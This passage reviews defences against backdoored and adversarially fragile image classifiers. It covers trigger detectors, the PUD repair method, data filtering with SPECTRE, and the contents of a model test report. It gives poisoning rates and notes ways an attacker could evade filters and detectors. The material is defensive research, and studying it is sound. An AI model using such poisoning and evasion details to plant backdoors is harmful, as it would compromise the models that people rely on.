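Karayalçin and colleagues tested another method that needs no trigger or images. It checks whether the early layers of a vision transformer are unusually well aligned with the output for one class. The scan takes about a minute. It easily detected WaNet and BppAttack, was borderline on SSBA, and failed on patch triggers. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

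Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten existing defences on two data sets. Each defence tended to do best against attacks that left a large trace in the place it inspected, and none reliably revealed all the traces. This supports using several detectors that work on different principles. However, AdvTrojan was not among the ten attacks, so the results don't show that such a combination would detect it.

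### Defences against both threats

A defence can sometimes make detection unnecessary by removing the backdoor and making the model robust at the same time. Niu and colleagues designed their method, *Progressive Unified Defense* (PUD), to do both. It starts from an infected model and a small set of pictures, some of which may be poisoned, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute perturbations on the current model and train it to give the correct labels for the perturbed pictures.
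2. Train it on the unperturbed pictures to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average the weights with those from earlier rounds.
4. Remove pictures on which the original and repaired models disagree, since these are probably poisoned.
5. Use the removed pictures to train the model away from the attacker's label.

The first step depends on the drift that Niu and colleagues observed. If perturbed pictures resemble triggered ones inside the network, training on the perturbed pictures with correct labels should break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Once that link is gone, the same step becomes ordinary adversarial training.

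On CIFAR-10, PUD lowered the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 1.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.67% to 93.34%. PUD also lowered WaNet's success rate from 99.50% to 0.76%. In a separate test, PUD reached 76.13% accuracy under PGD, compared with 77.49% for standard adversarial training.

The robustness figures are suspiciously high. Both exceed the best AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, even though Niu and colleagues used a fairly small network. Their PGD test was probably much easier than the standard one. In another of their experiments, a network backdoored with a blended trigger reached only 59.35% after repair.

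Niu and colleagues measured resistance to triggers and to perturbations separately, and report no test with both on the same picture. The separate results can't show that PUD would stop AdvTrojan, which is designed to do well on both tests. PUD's first step might not help much, because AdvTrojan suppresses fragile features until the trigger exposes them, so perturbations of clean pictures may not resemble the combined attack inside the network. Step 4 is more promising if the user's data contains some of AdvTrojan's poisoned pictures.

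Later work has used perturbation attacks to examine individual pictures. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found in 2025 that PGD needs more steps to change the classifier's answer for a triggered picture than for a clean one, and that the new answer is often the picture's correct class. Karayalçin and colleagues also saw roughly 20% to 50% of triggered pictures return to their original class in their transformers.

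AdvTrojan should produce the opposite of the first effect, because its trigger makes the classifier's answer easier to change by perturbing the picture. A user could try to flag pictures whose answers change unusually quickly under perturbation. This would probably work better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the infected classifier misread most perturbed pictures even without a working trigger, so too many ordinary pictures would look suspicious.

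### Controlling the data and the training

A four-way test covers only the triggers on the tester's list, whereas removing the attacker's influence over training blocks every trigger, including those no tester would think of.

Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed examine or repair a finished model, 33% work during training, and fewer than 5% work before training or combine stages. They argue that this focus on finished models neglects the stages at which defence is more effective. The focus is understandable, though, because someone who downloads a finished model can't intervene earlier.

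Control over the training data has to be almost complete. Niu and colleagues put 5,000 poisoned pictures into the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 pictures. When the poisoned pictures had a patch trigger, SPECTRE, an established filter, removed 4,259 of them and left 741. Tajalli and colleagues needed to poison only 150 pictures, or 0.3% of the same data set, for a patch trigger to work 100% of the time. A filter that catches 97% of 5,000 poisoned pictures would still leave 150.

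The results were similar when Niu and colleagues retrained a network after filtering its data. With SPECTRE's filter, the patch trigger still worked 93.08% of the time. PUD's own filter removed 4,992 of the 5,000 pictures, and the full method reduced the trigger's success rate to 1.1%. PUD's results are good against known attacks, but an attacker who knew how the filter worked could try to make poisoned pictures that it would classify as normal. Collecting pictures from trusted sources avoids this problem, but it is slower and often impractical for large data sets.

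Training the model in-house also does not prevent problems such as catastrophic overfitting and adversarial patches. Users therefore need tests even when they control the training, but in that case they can rely on the tests for the weaknesses that tests can find.

### What a test report should state

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that papers on backdoor attacks report the attacker's assumed access, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy, backdoor success rate, and measurements from the images, features and weights. That template suits researchers who know the trigger, but a report for someone deciding whether to use a model has to start from what the tester doesn't know.

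| What to state | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, beside that of similar models | tampering that damages ordinary performance | a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact |
| Robust accuracy, with the attacks, budget, number of steps and software | exact robust accuracy above the score | errors outside the budget, or inside it where the attacks fail to find them |
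| Certified accuracy, with the radius and how the tester measured distance | with very high probability, any successful trigger or perturbation within that distance of the certified pictures | larger changes |
| Accuracy with each trigger tried, alone and with a perturbation, beside a clean model's | a large effect from those triggers at those sizes and positions, under the attacks used | other triggers or stronger attacks |
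| Wrong answers under an untargeted attack, counted by class | nothing, though a strong drift is a warning | any kind of backdoor |
| Results of backdoor detectors, with their false-alarm rates | nothing with certainty, though a good detector makes the kinds of backdoor it reliably catches less likely | backdoors of other kinds |
| Who supplied the data, code and random numbers, and who could change the weights | tampering by people without access, if the records are accurate | insiders, poisoned pictures from trusted sources, and accidental weaknesses |

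The report should also state who will be able to alter the model's inputs. If strangers can, the results for visible patches matter more than a few points of robust accuracy at 8/255.

The wording of the main result also matters, because "robust to adversarial examples" can lead readers to apply the score to every input. "55% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, on pictures without added patterns" is longer, but it would be accurate even for a model like AdvTrojan that scored 55%, and readers could see that the figure doesn't cover pictures with a square in the corner.
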